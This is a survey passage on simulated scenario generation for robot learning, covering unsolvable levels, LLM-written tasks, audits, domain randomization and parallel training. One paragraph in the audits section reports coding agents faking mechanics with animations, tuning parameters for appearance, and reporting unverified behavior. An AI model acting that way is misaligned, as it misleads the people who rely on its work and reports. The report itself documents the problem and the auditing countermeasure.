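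The comparison needs some tolerance. In training, Prabhudesai and colleagues reward any answer within 5% of the simulated value, so a shortcut that is 3% off would earn the reward even though the two simulated answers differ. The filter should therefore treat answers that close as equal. The filter also removes problems with irrelevant parts, although recognizing what is irrelevant is a skill worth testing. It still seems worth using for training, because a small model improved much more on filtered questions than on unfiltered ones.

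### Why unsolvable scenarios are hard to detect

None of the Kinetix generator's own filters detects unsolvable levels, a problem Matthews and colleagues call largely intractable. One successful rollout proves that a level is solvable, but failed rollouts don't prove that it isn't, and there are too many possible action sequences to try them all. In a medium level with two motors, each running forward, backward or not at all, and two thrusters, each on or off, the agent can choose from 36 combinations at every step. Over 100 steps, that makes about 10¹⁵⁵ sequences.

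Learnability selection drops levels that the agent never solves, but it can't distinguish impossible levels from those that are too hard for the current agent. If an agent solves a level 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 attempts will all fail and the level will look unsolvable. This mistake does little harm in training, because the generator keeps producing new levels as the agent improves, but in a test set it would remove the hard levels that best tell strong agents apart. The problem is probably worse for levels with more parts, since Matthews and colleagues suspect that larger random levels are more often unsolvable.

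Another approach is to keep only scenarios that a solver has already solved. *PhyRoGen* (Droß, Orthey and Toussaint, 2026) generates puzzles in which one object blocks another, such as a door that has to open before a cube behind it can move. Each time the program adds an object, it runs a motion planner (an algorithm that searches for a collision-free path) up to twice. The planner must find no solution with the new object locked in place, because otherwise the puzzle doesn't need that object, and must find one when the object is free to move.

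If the planner finds a path, the puzzle is solvable, but a search that runs out of time doesn't prove that it is unsolvable. The generator may therefore keep an object that the puzzle doesn't need, or reject a solvable puzzle. Wrongly rejecting a puzzle is most likely when objects have to pass through narrow gaps, which this kind of planner often misses. Droß and colleagues list such gaps as a limitation of their method. The result also depends on the planner. They produced 24 puzzles and ran four planners 100 times on each. BIT\* solved every puzzle in all 100 runs, while RRT\* did so for only six puzzles. A generator that relied on a weak planner would reject many solvable puzzles and keep mostly easy ones.

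These planners move the objects directly, without a robot, so a robot might not be able to carry out their solutions. Droß and colleagues tested this separately, and a simulated KUKA arm on a mobile base carried out solutions to all 24 puzzles.

Requiring a complete solution would defeat the purpose of creating tasks that no current model can solve. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) aims to create such tasks, so it requires only demonstrations that each interaction in a task is physically possible, and it allows artificial forces to help. In one task, a humanoid robot has to copy a colored drawing of the Golden Gate Bridge onto a whiteboard. In one demonstration, the robot's hand holds a marker while an artificial force pulls off the cap. In another, an artificial force presses the markers along all 34 strokes. These demonstrations show that the caps come off and the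 ink works, but not that the robot can do everything in sequence. Three frontier models attempted 25 of the paper's test tasks and completed none, but that result alone can't distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones.

### Scenes and tasks written by language models

Hand-written parts and rules limit a generator to what its designer thought of. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write scenes, goals and success predicates as code. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. They ask whether each generated world runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it means what the designer intended.

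In *RoboGen* (2023), the language model GPT-4 proposes tasks, chooses the objects with their sizes and positions, and writes the reward functions. A manual review of 155 generated tasks found 13 with a faulty scene and 6 with a faulty reward or breakdown into steps. One task involved loading paper into a printer whose 3D model had no movable tray. In other cases, GPT-4 couldn't determine whether a joint angle of zero meant that a door was open or closed. The same kind of problem produced a reward that encouraged unfolding a chair when the task was to fold it.

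The review found faults in at most 12% of the tasks, but many more can fail in use. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often generated tasks ran without a software error and how often an automatic solver then completed them, for both its own generator and RoboGen.

| Generator and kind of task | Ran without error | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GenSim2, single-step | 94% | 78% |
| RoboGen, single-step | 94% | 58% |
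| GenSim2, multi-step, assembled from existing tasks | 100% | 68% |
| GenSim2, multi-step, broken down by GPT-4 | 83% | 54% |
| GenSim2, multi-step, broken down by OpenAI's o1 | 87% | 60% |
| RoboGen, multi-step | 76% | 43% |

In every row, some tasks ran but were never solved. The difference depends on the solvers as well as the tasks, because each generator came with its own solver. Hua and colleagues attribute RoboGen's lower scores to its reliance on reinforcement learning with generated rewards, which they consider more fragile than their motion planner. Assembling tasks from a library worked best, they explain, because the individual steps already existed, so most failures arose in chaining them together.

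The hardest check to automate is whether a task's success condition matches what the designer intended. *GenSim* (2023), a paper on an earlier system that uses GPT-4 to write simulation tasks, lists descriptions that don't match the actual goal among the system's common failures. A person needs about 10 seconds to check one of these tasks, so reviewing a thousand would take under three hours. But people disagree about which tasks are acceptable. Li and colleagues report that in a test on 30 GenSim tasks, three users approved 80%, 63% and 41%.

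Newer systems still need this review. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that 76% of its generated tasks fully matched their instructions, and recommends that users check scenes and tasks before relying on them. Its generator used only 29% of the available success conditions, mostly the dependable ones, which probably raised the match rate but reduced variety.

Automatic repair can also hide faults. *SR-Platform* (2026), which turns text descriptions into MuJoCo scenes, needed at least one retry for 34 of 300 generated objects. If retries keep failing, the program substitutes a simpler shape so that the scene still loads. A check that only tests whether the scene runs would miss the substitution, even if it left a mug that could no longer hold anything.

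Restricting what the model writes seems to help. Prabhudesai and colleagues took three exam problems that Sim2Reason's language couldn't yet express and asked a language-model agent to build each one twice, once in raw MuJoCo XML and once by extending the language. The XML worked for one problem, and the failures involved wrong positions, badly configured joints or missing parts. Extending the language worked for all three, after minor corrections. Three problems are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result makes sense, since the language handles much of the detail that the agent got wrong in XML.

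### Audits of generated worlds

Some recent audits test generated scenes by trying to interact with the objects in them. *ScIntBench* (2026) specified 2,436 interactions, such as opening a fridge, and found that 1,534 (63%) were impossible because the object was missing or lacked the necessary physical parts. One generator produced a fridge that looked convincing but had no working door joint. In scenes from two other generators, the fridge door moved less than half a degree, when the task required 60°. In another scene, pushing a chair knocked two unrelated books off a table.

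Checks on a scene at rest miss most of these faults. *EmbodiedStudio* (2026) includes a settling test, which simulates five seconds of gravity and counts how many objects stay roughly where they were. This catches floating cups and unstable furniture, but a fridge that can't open would pass because it doesn't move. *EmbodiedStudio* therefore checks separately for required moving parts, clear access paths and container openings.

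Passing automated checks also doesn't guarantee that a task is possible. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests robot policies on 8,000 scenarios in which something changes, such as the position of the target. All 8,000 passed checks for stability, support, visibility and unwanted contact. But those checks don't establish that a robot can still finish the task after the change, and the human review of feasibility is incomplete, so a policy may fail a scenario because the task is impossible.

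*Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) reports that an agent completed about 38% of the generated tasks it attempted. The paper attributes failures on another 38% to the agent, on 12% to the design of the task and on 12% to the software interface. Excluding the last two groups would raise the success rate to about 50% without any change in the agent. That figure still assumes that every failure blamed on the agent occurred on a solvable task.

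When coding agents write the physics as well as the scene, an audit has to cover both. Aggarwal and Welleck found that agents left to themselves sometimes replaced missing mechanics with animations, adjusted parameters until the result looked right, or reported behavior they had never verified. Their process therefore has four auditing agents read the code and rerun the experiments over three rounds. One of the four tries to break the simulation using only legal robot commands. According to Li and colleagues, that agent found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations.

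The creator and the auditors were all Claude Opus 5.5, so they may share blind spots. External measurements are a more independent check. For a wine-pouring simulation, Aggarwal and Welleck compared how fast the simulated bottle emptied with published measurements of a real bottle.

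## Choosing the ranges of the hidden physical parameters

The designer of a scenario generator has to choose a range for each hidden parameter, such as friction, mass or motor delay. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the real robot's value, and if it is too wide, it can make the task harder to learn or the policy overcautious. Some methods set the ranges using simulation alone, while others start from measurements of the real system.

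### A wide range and a narrow one

In the block task, the block must stop between 0.8 and 1.2 m away. Since d = v²/(2μg), a release speed v succeeds if the friction coefficient μ satisfies

$$\frac{v^2}{2.4\,g} \ \le\ \mu\ \le\ \frac{v^2}{1.6\,g}$$

The upper limit is always 1.5 times the lower one, so a single speed can cover a range of friction only if the largest value is at most 1.5 times the smallest. The table shows the outcome for three training ranges when the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.25.

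| Training range for μ | Speed chosen | Success in training | Stop on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.60 | 3.07 m/s | 50% | 1.92 m, miss |
| 0.35–0.45 | 2.80 m/s | 100% | 1.60 m, miss |
| 0.22–0.29 | 2.21 m/s | 100% | 1.00 m, success |

The range 0.35–0.45 fails because it doesn't include the real floor's value. The range 0.20–0.60 includes it, but the block overshoots by even more because the best average score comes from a fast push that works on all floors from 0.4 to 0.6 and on none below 0.4. The last range is narrow and includes the real floor's value, but choosing it requires knowing something about the real floor.

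A wider range also reduces accuracy when a single speed does work across all of it. The earlier push at 2.6 m/s works for any friction from 0.3 to 0.4, but the block can stop 15 cm from the mark. A policy given the friction would hit the mark every time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same trade-off for robots, where a policy trained across very different dynamics may favor actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave conservatively even on a robot that matches the standard model.

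*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a humanoid's walking policy. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.27 m/s with wide ones and 0.20 m/s with a set the researchers had tuned for the robot. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tests four range widths with several algorithms and tasks. Scores did not improve steadily as the ranges widened, and for several pairs of algorithm and task they got worse.

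A similar pattern appears when the randomized quantity is visible to the robot. In *AffordSim* (2026), a real arm had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed within a 10 cm window. The VLA Pi 0.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 trials after training on a 10 cm window, in 5 after training on 20 cm, and in 4 after training on 30 cm. The difference between 5 and 4 successes could easily be chance. The number of demonstrations also grew with the window, from 300 to 2,700, so the gain from 3 to 5 successes may come partly from more data.

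### A randomization table from a real project

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, trained a robot arm in simulation to assemble a small table. They drew these values at random during reinforcement learning:

| Quantity | Change to the standard value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Robot mass | multiplied by | 0.5–1.5 |
| Robot friction | multiplied by | 0.7–1.3 |
| Joint limits, stiffness and damping | multiplied by | 1.00–1.01 |
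| Object mass | multiplied by | 0.5–1.5 |
| Object friction (sliding, rolling and twisting) | multiplied by | 0.5–1.5 |
| Object bounciness | increased by | 0–1.0 |
| Object softness | increased by | 0–1.0 |
| Gravity | increased by | 0–0.4 |

Object friction can triple from one scenario to another, while joint stiffness varies by at most 1%. If the standard friction coefficient were 0.4, the object row would give the same 0.2–0.6 range as the block example, where the best single push fails half the time. The arm's task is easier than that single push because the arm can use the result of each movement to correct the next.

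On the real robot, policies trained with randomization and artificially distorted sensor data succeeded in an average of 36% of trials across four tasks, compared with 11% for direct transfer. The sensor distortions may account for part of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the physical ranges.

Designers usually choose the ranges of hidden physical parameters by judgment. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) note that researchers on earlier projects set them by hand, presumably using trial and error and their knowledge of the task. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) write that researchers typically adjust the ranges after a failed transfer without learning why it failed.

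### What to vary, and which values belong together

Randomizing some quantities helps much more than randomizing others. For VLAs, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the largest gains from varying the camera's position and the table's height. Varying the background or lighting alone helped less, and varying everything at once worked best. Drawing a new background or camera position for every frame, instead of once per rollout, raised success rates on real robots by roughly another 3–8%. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), randomizing the motor controllers' gains had no clear benefit on the real robot.

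Drawing each parameter independently can also produce combinations that don't occur in reality. A surface has a static friction coefficient, which applies before sliding starts, and a dynamic one, which applies during sliding and can't exceed the static one. The bicycle project found that Isaac Lab's standard routine draws the two independently and then lowers the dynamic value to the static one if it is larger. If both have the same range, half of all scenarios are adjusted this way and end up with two identical coefficients.

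The project's replacement draws the dynamic value first, then the static value between that and the top of the range. This removes the pile-up but also changes the averages. For a range of 0.2–0.6, the mean static coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and the mean dynamic coefficient from 0.33 to 0.40. Anyone who switches routines should therefore recheck the ranges.

### Choosing scenarios without real data

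#### Uniform sampling

The simplest method gives every value in a range the same chance. It needs enough draws, because a policy can do well on a small sample by luck. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* defines the resulting optimism, the simulation optimization bias, as

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right] - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right] \ \ge\ 0$$

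Here Ĵₙ is a policy's average score on n sampled settings, and J(π, ξ) is its expected score in setting ξ. The first term is the score the best policy appears to achieve on the sample, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score any policy can achieve over the whole distribution.

For the block with friction uniform on 0.2–0.6, the second term is 0.5. With one sampled floor, some speed always succeeds, so the apparent score is 1 and the bias is 0.5. With two sampled floors, a single speed suits both in 62.5% of cases and only one of them in the remaining cases, so the apparent score is 0.81 and the bias is 0.31. More samples reduce the bias further. The paper's algorithm estimates a closely related quantity and stops training when that estimate is small enough. Its policies worked on a real ball-balancing plate and a real cart with a pendulum without further training. The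 bias measures only the effect of sampling, so it can be small even if the range excludes the real floor.

#### Automatic widening

Automatic domain randomization starts with narrow ranges and widens each one as the policy learns to succeed within it. OpenAI introduced it in 2019 with a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. The designer doesn't have to guess the final widths, and the task gets harder as the policy improves. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as turning randomization into a curriculum.

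For the block, the method might start at μ = 0.40 and widen the range equally in both directions as long as a single speed succeeds at every value in it. It would stop at 0.32–0.48, where the top is 1.5 times the bottom. The real floor, with μ = 0.25, would still lie outside, because the method sets the range by how much variation the policy can handle, not by the real system's parameters.

#### Active sampling

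Mehta and colleagues showed that uniform sampling can result in too much training on easy settings. In a simulated spacecraft-landing game, they varied the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20, with a standard value of 13. Weaker engines made landing harder. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than agents trained on strengths sampled uniformly from all of it.

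Since designers rarely know the hard settings in advance, the method trains a second learner to propose them:

1. The second learner proposes several settings.
2. The current policy runs in each of them and in a fixed reference setting.
3. A classifier estimates from each rollout whether it came from a proposed setting or the reference.
4. The second learner earns more reward when the rollouts from its settings are easy to recognize.
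5. The policy trains on the proposed settings.

As the policy learns to handle a setting, its rollouts there become more like the reference rollouts, so the reward falls and the proposals shift to other settings. In the landing game, sampling was nearly uniform for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines and later on weak ones.

The method uses differences in behavior as a measure of difficulty, but the measure is imperfect. A rough floor requires a faster push than a smooth one, so a policy that had mastered both would still behave differently on them. The method can also waste effort on impossible settings if the range includes them. The landing task is unsolvable below a strength of 7.5, but the researchers had excluded those settings by setting the lower limit at 8.

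#### Adversarial sampling

Adversarial methods train for the worst case instead of the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi}\ J(\pi, \xi)$$

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a version by Pinto and colleagues in which a second agent learns to apply disturbances that destabilize the first.

The result of worst-case training depends heavily on the reward. With friction from 0.2 to 0.6 and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, every push speed fails somewhere in the range, so all speeds have the same worst case and training has nothing to improve. If the penalty is the distance from the mark, the best worst-case speed is 2.42 m/s, which never misses by more than 0.5 m. It lands in the zone on only 31% of the range, compared with 50% for 3.07 m/s, but the faster push can overshoot the mark by 1.4 m. Worst-case training therefore makes more sense when the size of a miss matters than when only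 the number of successes counts.

### What the theory proves

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* provides mathematical guarantees for the method. It measures the loss from not knowing the real system in advance:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

V\*ᵣₑₐₗ is the total reward of the best possible policy on the real system, and V^π ᵣₑₐₗ is the total reward of policy π on the same system. Both are rewards on the real system, so this is not the performance gap defined earlier.

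The main result requires several assumptions:

- The real system is exactly one of the simulator's M settings.
- In every setting, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.
- The policy can remember what has happened so far in the rollout.
- Training finds the policy with the best average score over all M settings, each equally likely.

For a rollout of H steps, the loss is then at most on the order of

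$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

A useless policy could lose an amount proportional to the rollout length H. The bound on the agent's loss grows only as the square root of H, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so a rollout 100 times longer raises the bound tenfold, and the bound per step falls. If every two settings also differ clearly in the effect of at least one action, the agent can find out which setting it is in, and the bound grows only as a power of log H.

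The proof uses only one fact about the trained policy, that it has the best average score. Suppose some policy with memory loses at most C in every setting, for instance by testing its surroundings first and then acting on what it finds. The trained policy's average loss is then also at most C, so its losses over all M settings add up to at most MC. Its loss on the real system therefore cannot exceed MC, even if it loses nothing in the other settings.

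The paper also proves that no policy can guarantee a loss below order √(DMH) for every possible set of settings, so the worst-case loss must grow with the length of the rollout.

Friction can take infinitely many values, so it requires a different bound. This bound assumes that scores change smoothly near the real system, and its main term is divided by ν, the probability that the generator draws a setting close to the real one. This is a reason to avoid making the ranges wider than necessary. Doubling the ranges of five independent parameters makes ν 32 times smaller and, other things equal, the main term 32 times larger. However, the bound is an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss may grow much less.

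The block task violates the second assumption. The policy can't bring the block back once it has slid past the zone, and with only one push it can't learn the friction first. The paper shows that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H. A robot that can fall and break has the same problem. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that all the bounds known to its authors require at least a finite set of actions, while most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. The theory explains why memory and a well-placed range help, but it can't guarantee that a policy will work on a particular robot.

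### Measuring the real system first

System identification estimates the simulator's parameters from real measurements. One push is enough to estimate the block's friction coefficient. If the block is released at 2.0 m/s and slides 0.82 m, then μ = v²/(2gd) = 0.25. A 2% error in the measured speed changes this estimate by about 4%. Even a ±10% margin gives a range of only 0.225–0.275, which a single speed can cover.

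Robots have many parameters at once, so the usual method searches for the values that best reproduce a recorded motion:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_{t} \left\| s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) \right\|^2$$

The simulator receives the same commands as the real robot, and the sum compares their sequences of states. *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) traces the approach in robotics to Atkeson and colleagues, who used regression to estimate the masses and inertias of a robot's links and load. Later researchers added friction and motor parameters.

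*SimVLA* (2026) describes running 4,096 candidate simulations in parallel, which cut the search from hours to minutes. A candidate passes only if its errors in hand position, hand rotation and joint angles all stay below set limits at every time step. Earlier work matched only joint angles, but this system also checks the hand because its policy commands the hand's position.

The available sensors limit which parameters engineers can identify. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a way to design motions that make parameters easier to estimate, and tests it on a real Booster K1 humanoid. The robot had joint sensors and a motion sensor but no external tracking cameras, so the researchers estimated properties of the motors and joints, such as the delay in torque, and left out the body's center of mass and inertia. All three identification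 methods they tried predicted new motions better than the standard model.

### Randomizing around the measured values

Measurement and randomization work well together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important dynamics first when a task needs precision, then randomizing whatever remains uncertain. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *PIN-WM* on pushing a T-shaped object to a target and flipping a mug from its side to upside down.

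One system takes video of a robot pushing an object and adjusts the simulated mass, inertia, friction and bounciness until the simulated images match the video. Its differentiable physics engine computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the motion, which shows whether to raise or lower that parameter. Training then draws every parameter from within 10% of its fitted value.

In simulated tests, where the true values were known, success fell steadily as the range grew:

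| Training range | Push | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| True values, no variation | 98% | 89% |
| Fitted values ±10% | 97% | 83% |
| A quarter of the broad range, around the true values | 78% | 61% |
| Half of the broad range, around the true values | 56% | 43% |
| The full broad range | 33% | 32% |

On the real robot, with 20 trials per task, broad randomization succeeded in 10% of pushes and 25% of flips. Fitted values without variation reached 65% and 60%, and adding the ±10% variation raised the rates to 75% and 65%. Most of the gain came from fitting. The variation added only two successful pushes and one successful flip, which is too few to show that it helped. The drop from 97% in the simulated push test to 75% on the real robot suggests that slightly wrong parameter values did not cause all the remaining errors.

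#### Fitting a distribution

A single fitted value isn't enough if the real conditions vary. Suppose a robot must push blocks on three floors with friction coefficients of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.29. A distribution fitted to all three describes the floors better than their average. A block pushed at 2.21 m/s would stop at 1.14, 1.00 and 0.86 m, all inside the zone. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a method by Tiboni and colleagues that estimates suitable ranges from previously recorded real data, partly to compensate for effects that the simulator omits.

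Vuong and colleagues argue that matching the motion is only a proxy for the real aim, which is a high score on the real system. Their method optimizes that score directly:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\ J_{\text{real}}\left(\pi_{\phi}\right)$$

Here φ holds the mean and variance of each parameter, and π_φ is the policy trained on that distribution. Each candidate φ requires a complete training run and then a test on the target system.

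The experiments transferred simulated one-legged and two-legged robots from DART to MuJoCo, a second physics engine that stood in for reality. Optimizing the parameter distribution raised the average score by 102% for the one-legged robot and 80% for the two-legged one, over five repetitions each. The initial distribution was crude, with a variance of 1 for every parameter, whether a mass, a damping coefficient or gravity. The gains show that the distribution matters, but they would probably be smaller if compared with carefully chosen ranges. On hardware, testing each candidate distribution would also take robot time.

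### When different parameters fit the same data

Several sets of parameters can explain the same observations, so a good fit doesn't prove that the parameters are right. Li and colleagues call system identification inherently ill-posed for this reason. The block's stopping distance, for example, doesn't depend on its mass, so an engineer can't determine the mass by measuring that distance, however many pushes they record.

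The methods were compared for accuracy by estimating one parameter at a time, with the others fixed at their true values. In the pushing task, PIN-WM estimated friction within 2% but put the mass at 0.76 kg instead of 1.00 kg. A range of ±10% around that estimate would exclude the true mass. The error may do little harm in pushing, where mass has a small effect on how far an object slides, but it could matter if the robot later had to lift the object.

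Different combinations of parameters can also produce nearly the same motion. A block pushed at 2.0 m/s stops after about 0.82 m on a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and also on a floor with a coefficient of 0.30 that slopes 2.9° downward in the direction of the push. Repeating the push at other speeds wouldn't distinguish the two floors, because the deceleration doesn't depend on speed. Pushing the block back the other way would, because it would stop after 0.58 m on the sloping floor and 0.82 m on the level one. The choice of test motions therefore matters as much as the number of recordings. If no available motion can distinguish two explanations, the training distribution should include both.

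### When the simulator lacks the mechanism

Sometimes no parameter value fits because the simulator leaves out a physical effect. Suppose the real floor has a friction coefficient μ of 0.2 and a sticky film that adds a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed. A block released at 1 m/s would slide as far as if μ were 0.23 and there were no film, and one released at 3 m/s as far as if μ were 0.30, so no constant coefficient reproduces both distances.

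Randomization can still help here, because a range of 0.23–0.30 covers the apparent friction at both speeds. The top of that range is less than 1.5 times the bottom, so one speed can succeed across all of it. But if the floor slopes sideways, the block curves as it slides, and no coefficient can reproduce that on a simulated level floor, where friction always acts directly against the motion. An engineer who sees fitted values change systematically with speed or direction should suspect a missing effect before widening the range.

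To prepare a policy for unknown effects, Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, varied the leg lengths of a simulated robot, which they already knew exactly. During training, they changed the length of each segment of the robot's four legs by up to 50% in either direction. The resulting policies coped with several kinds of change absent from training, including changes to the robot's body, motors and the ground. Policies trained with varied dynamics coped with other changes in dynamics but typically failed on the rest. The researchers suggest that leg length affects nearly every force on the robot, so varying it exposes the policy to a wider range of states, whereas friction matters only during certain contacts. They tested the policies only in simulation, so the finding still needs confirmation on a real robot.

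#### Learned corrections to the simulator

A residual model adds a learned correction to the engine's prediction:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t;\, \xi) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

The engine f computes the next state, and a neural network r, trained on the differences between real and simulated motion, corrects it. For the sticky floor, r would learn the extra slowing at each speed. Other versions change the actions sent to the simulator instead of the states it outputs.

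Aljalbout and colleagues list applications of learned simulator corrections to contact, soft robot arms and the aerodynamic forces on fast drones. The best-known success is the drone-racing system that beat human champions in 2023, which trained in a simulator that included corrections learned from real flights.

A residual model is reliable only near its training data. If engineers recorded pushes between 1 and 3 m/s, the correction at 5 m/s is a guess, and a policy that scores well at that speed may be relying on an error in the network. The recordings should therefore cover the speeds and forces that the finished policy will use, which may mean collecting more data after each round of training.

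#### Learned corrections to the policy

Jiang and colleagues left the simulator as it was and corrected the policy's actions. A person watched the real arm and took over by remote control whenever it went wrong. A second network learned when to intervene and how each correction changed the joint positions. With 227 recorded runs over the four assembly tasks, average success rose to 81%, compared with 36% for randomization and data augmentation.

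The method also handled gaps that the original ranges could not cover. In one test, the researchers fitted the real gripper with fingers 9 cm shorter than the simulated ones. In another, they made the motor controller stop before reaching its target. Over five such tests, the corrected policy succeeded 77% of the time. It also succeeded 75% of the time at assembling a lamp, which was not one of the four training tasks. The person doesn't have to know which physical effect is missing, but someone must be able to supervise the robot safely while it still makes mistakes.

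### Training on real and simulated data together

Real data can also go directly into training. For a policy that learns by imitating demonstrations, the simplest version mixes two losses:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{real}}$$

Each loss measures how far the policy's actions differ from those in the demonstrations, and α sets the weight of the simulated demonstrations. The simulated data add variety, while the real data include unmodeled effects. Some methods rely on the simulator selectively. For example, Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method by Niu and colleagues that reduces the influence of simulated experience where it disagrees most with real dynamics.

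*Physical AI* describes a 2025 study in which Maddukuri and colleagues trained a robot arm and a humanoid on simulated and real data together. Adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38% on average, and it still helped when the real dataset grew to 400 demonstrations. The survey also reports two- to sevenfold increases in success when real data are scarce, but these gains level off unless the real dataset grows too.

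## Training an agent on a stream of generated scenarios

Once the designer has set the ranges, a computer runs thousands of copies of the simulator at once, each with its own scenario. A single policy controls the agent in every copy. The training program uses the results to adjust the policy, then repeats the process, usually thousands of times.

### The training loop

One round has four steps:

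1. The generator draws latent parameters and a starting state for every copy.
2. The policy acts in all the copies for a fixed number of steps while the program records observations, actions and rewards. When a rollout ends early, that copy gets a new scenario.
3. The learning algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had predicted. The difference is the action's *advantage*, A.
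4. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

The standard algorithm in sim-to-real work is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how far one round can move the policy. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

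The ratio ρ measures how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded action a after observation o. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If an action turned out well, raising its probability beyond 1 + ε times the old value does not increase PPO's objective. This limit is useful because the recorded data come from the old policy and become unreliable for judging the new one once it behaves very differently.

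Matthews and colleagues used PPO to train a general agent on Kinetix puzzles. In each round, 2,048 copies of the agent ran for 256 steps each, producing 524,288 steps of experience. PPO went through this data eight times, in 32 batches per pass, making 256 small adjustments with ε = 0.02, and then discarded it. The full budget of 5 billion steps amounts to about 9,500 rounds.

Discarding data is wasteful when simulation is slow. *Off-policy* algorithms instead store past experience and learn from it repeatedly.

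### What parallel simulation changed

In 2018, OpenAI needed hundreds of machines to train its robot hand. *Isaac Gym* (2021) described a way to run both physics and learning on one GPU, and reported that this made training 100 to 1,000 times faster.

Much of the speedup comes from accelerating the work around the physics. In the driving simulator of *SceneFactory* (2026), the physics solver took 2,934 of the 5,683 ms that the older setup needed, and most of the rest went to building observations and computing rewards. Running the whole loop on the GPU, with a separate physics scene for each world, cut the total to 135 ms. Accelerating the solver alone would have left about 2,800 ms. Jax2D, the engine behind Kinetix, is about 4.5 times faster than the older Box2D when only the engines run, but more than 30 times faster during training.

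*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the physics speed of seven simulators on a consumer GPU with 12 GB of memory, with as many copies as each simulator supported. One scene contained a robot arm moving randomly, and the other contained a stack of 27 falling cubes. The table gives five of the seven simulators. MJX is another GPU version of MuJoCo, and ManiSkill, like Isaac Lab, uses PhysX.

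| Simulator | Arm, steps per second | Cubes, steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11.1 million | 22,000 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3.5 million | 166,000 |
| MJX | 1.9 million | 5,300 |
| Isaac Lab | 1.9 million | 472,000 |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 74,000 |

Each step covered 10 ms, so Genesis simulated about 31 hours of arm motion per second of real time. It was roughly 500 times slower on the cubes, where Isaac Lab was the fastest of the five. Simulating soft materials is slower still. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) reports 2.03 million steps per second for balancing a pole on a cart and 8,860 for pushing a soft body.

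Faster simulation also doesn't speed up training by the same factor, because learning takes time too. In *FlashNav* (2026), going from 64 to 1,024 copies made the simulator 3.9 to 8.2 times faster, depending on the robot, but made training only 1.69 times faster for the one robot measured. *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports a more useful figure, the number of steps divided by the total simulation and learning time. Jax2D alone can run 9 million steps per second, but the Kinetix agent trained on medium levels at about 31,000 steps per second, or about 9 hours per billion steps.

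Running physics simulations in parallel can also make results harder to reproduce, because in some simulators a fixed seed reproduces the scenario but not the motion that follows. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball into a stack of 2 cm cubes in 16 identical copies, with fixed seeds and no randomization. The cubes' final positions differed between copies by an average of 4.2 cm in Isaac Lab and 4.6 cm in MuJoCo Warp, whose results also changed from run to run. Genesis and MJX showed no differences. The likely cause of the differences is that a GPU adds numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and collisions amplify the errors.

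### Training in minutes

Short training times matter because engineers rarely succeed on the first attempt. They try a policy on the robot, find a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used an off-policy algorithm called FastSAC to train walking policies for two humanoids on one consumer GPU. They trained with rough terrain, random pushes, delayed actions, and varied mass and friction. When the pushes came every one to three seconds, FastSAC still learned quickly but PPO struggled. In separate runs on four GPUs, the researchers trained policies for one of the robots, a Unitree G1, to follow human motions, and the real robot performed a dance of more than two minutes.

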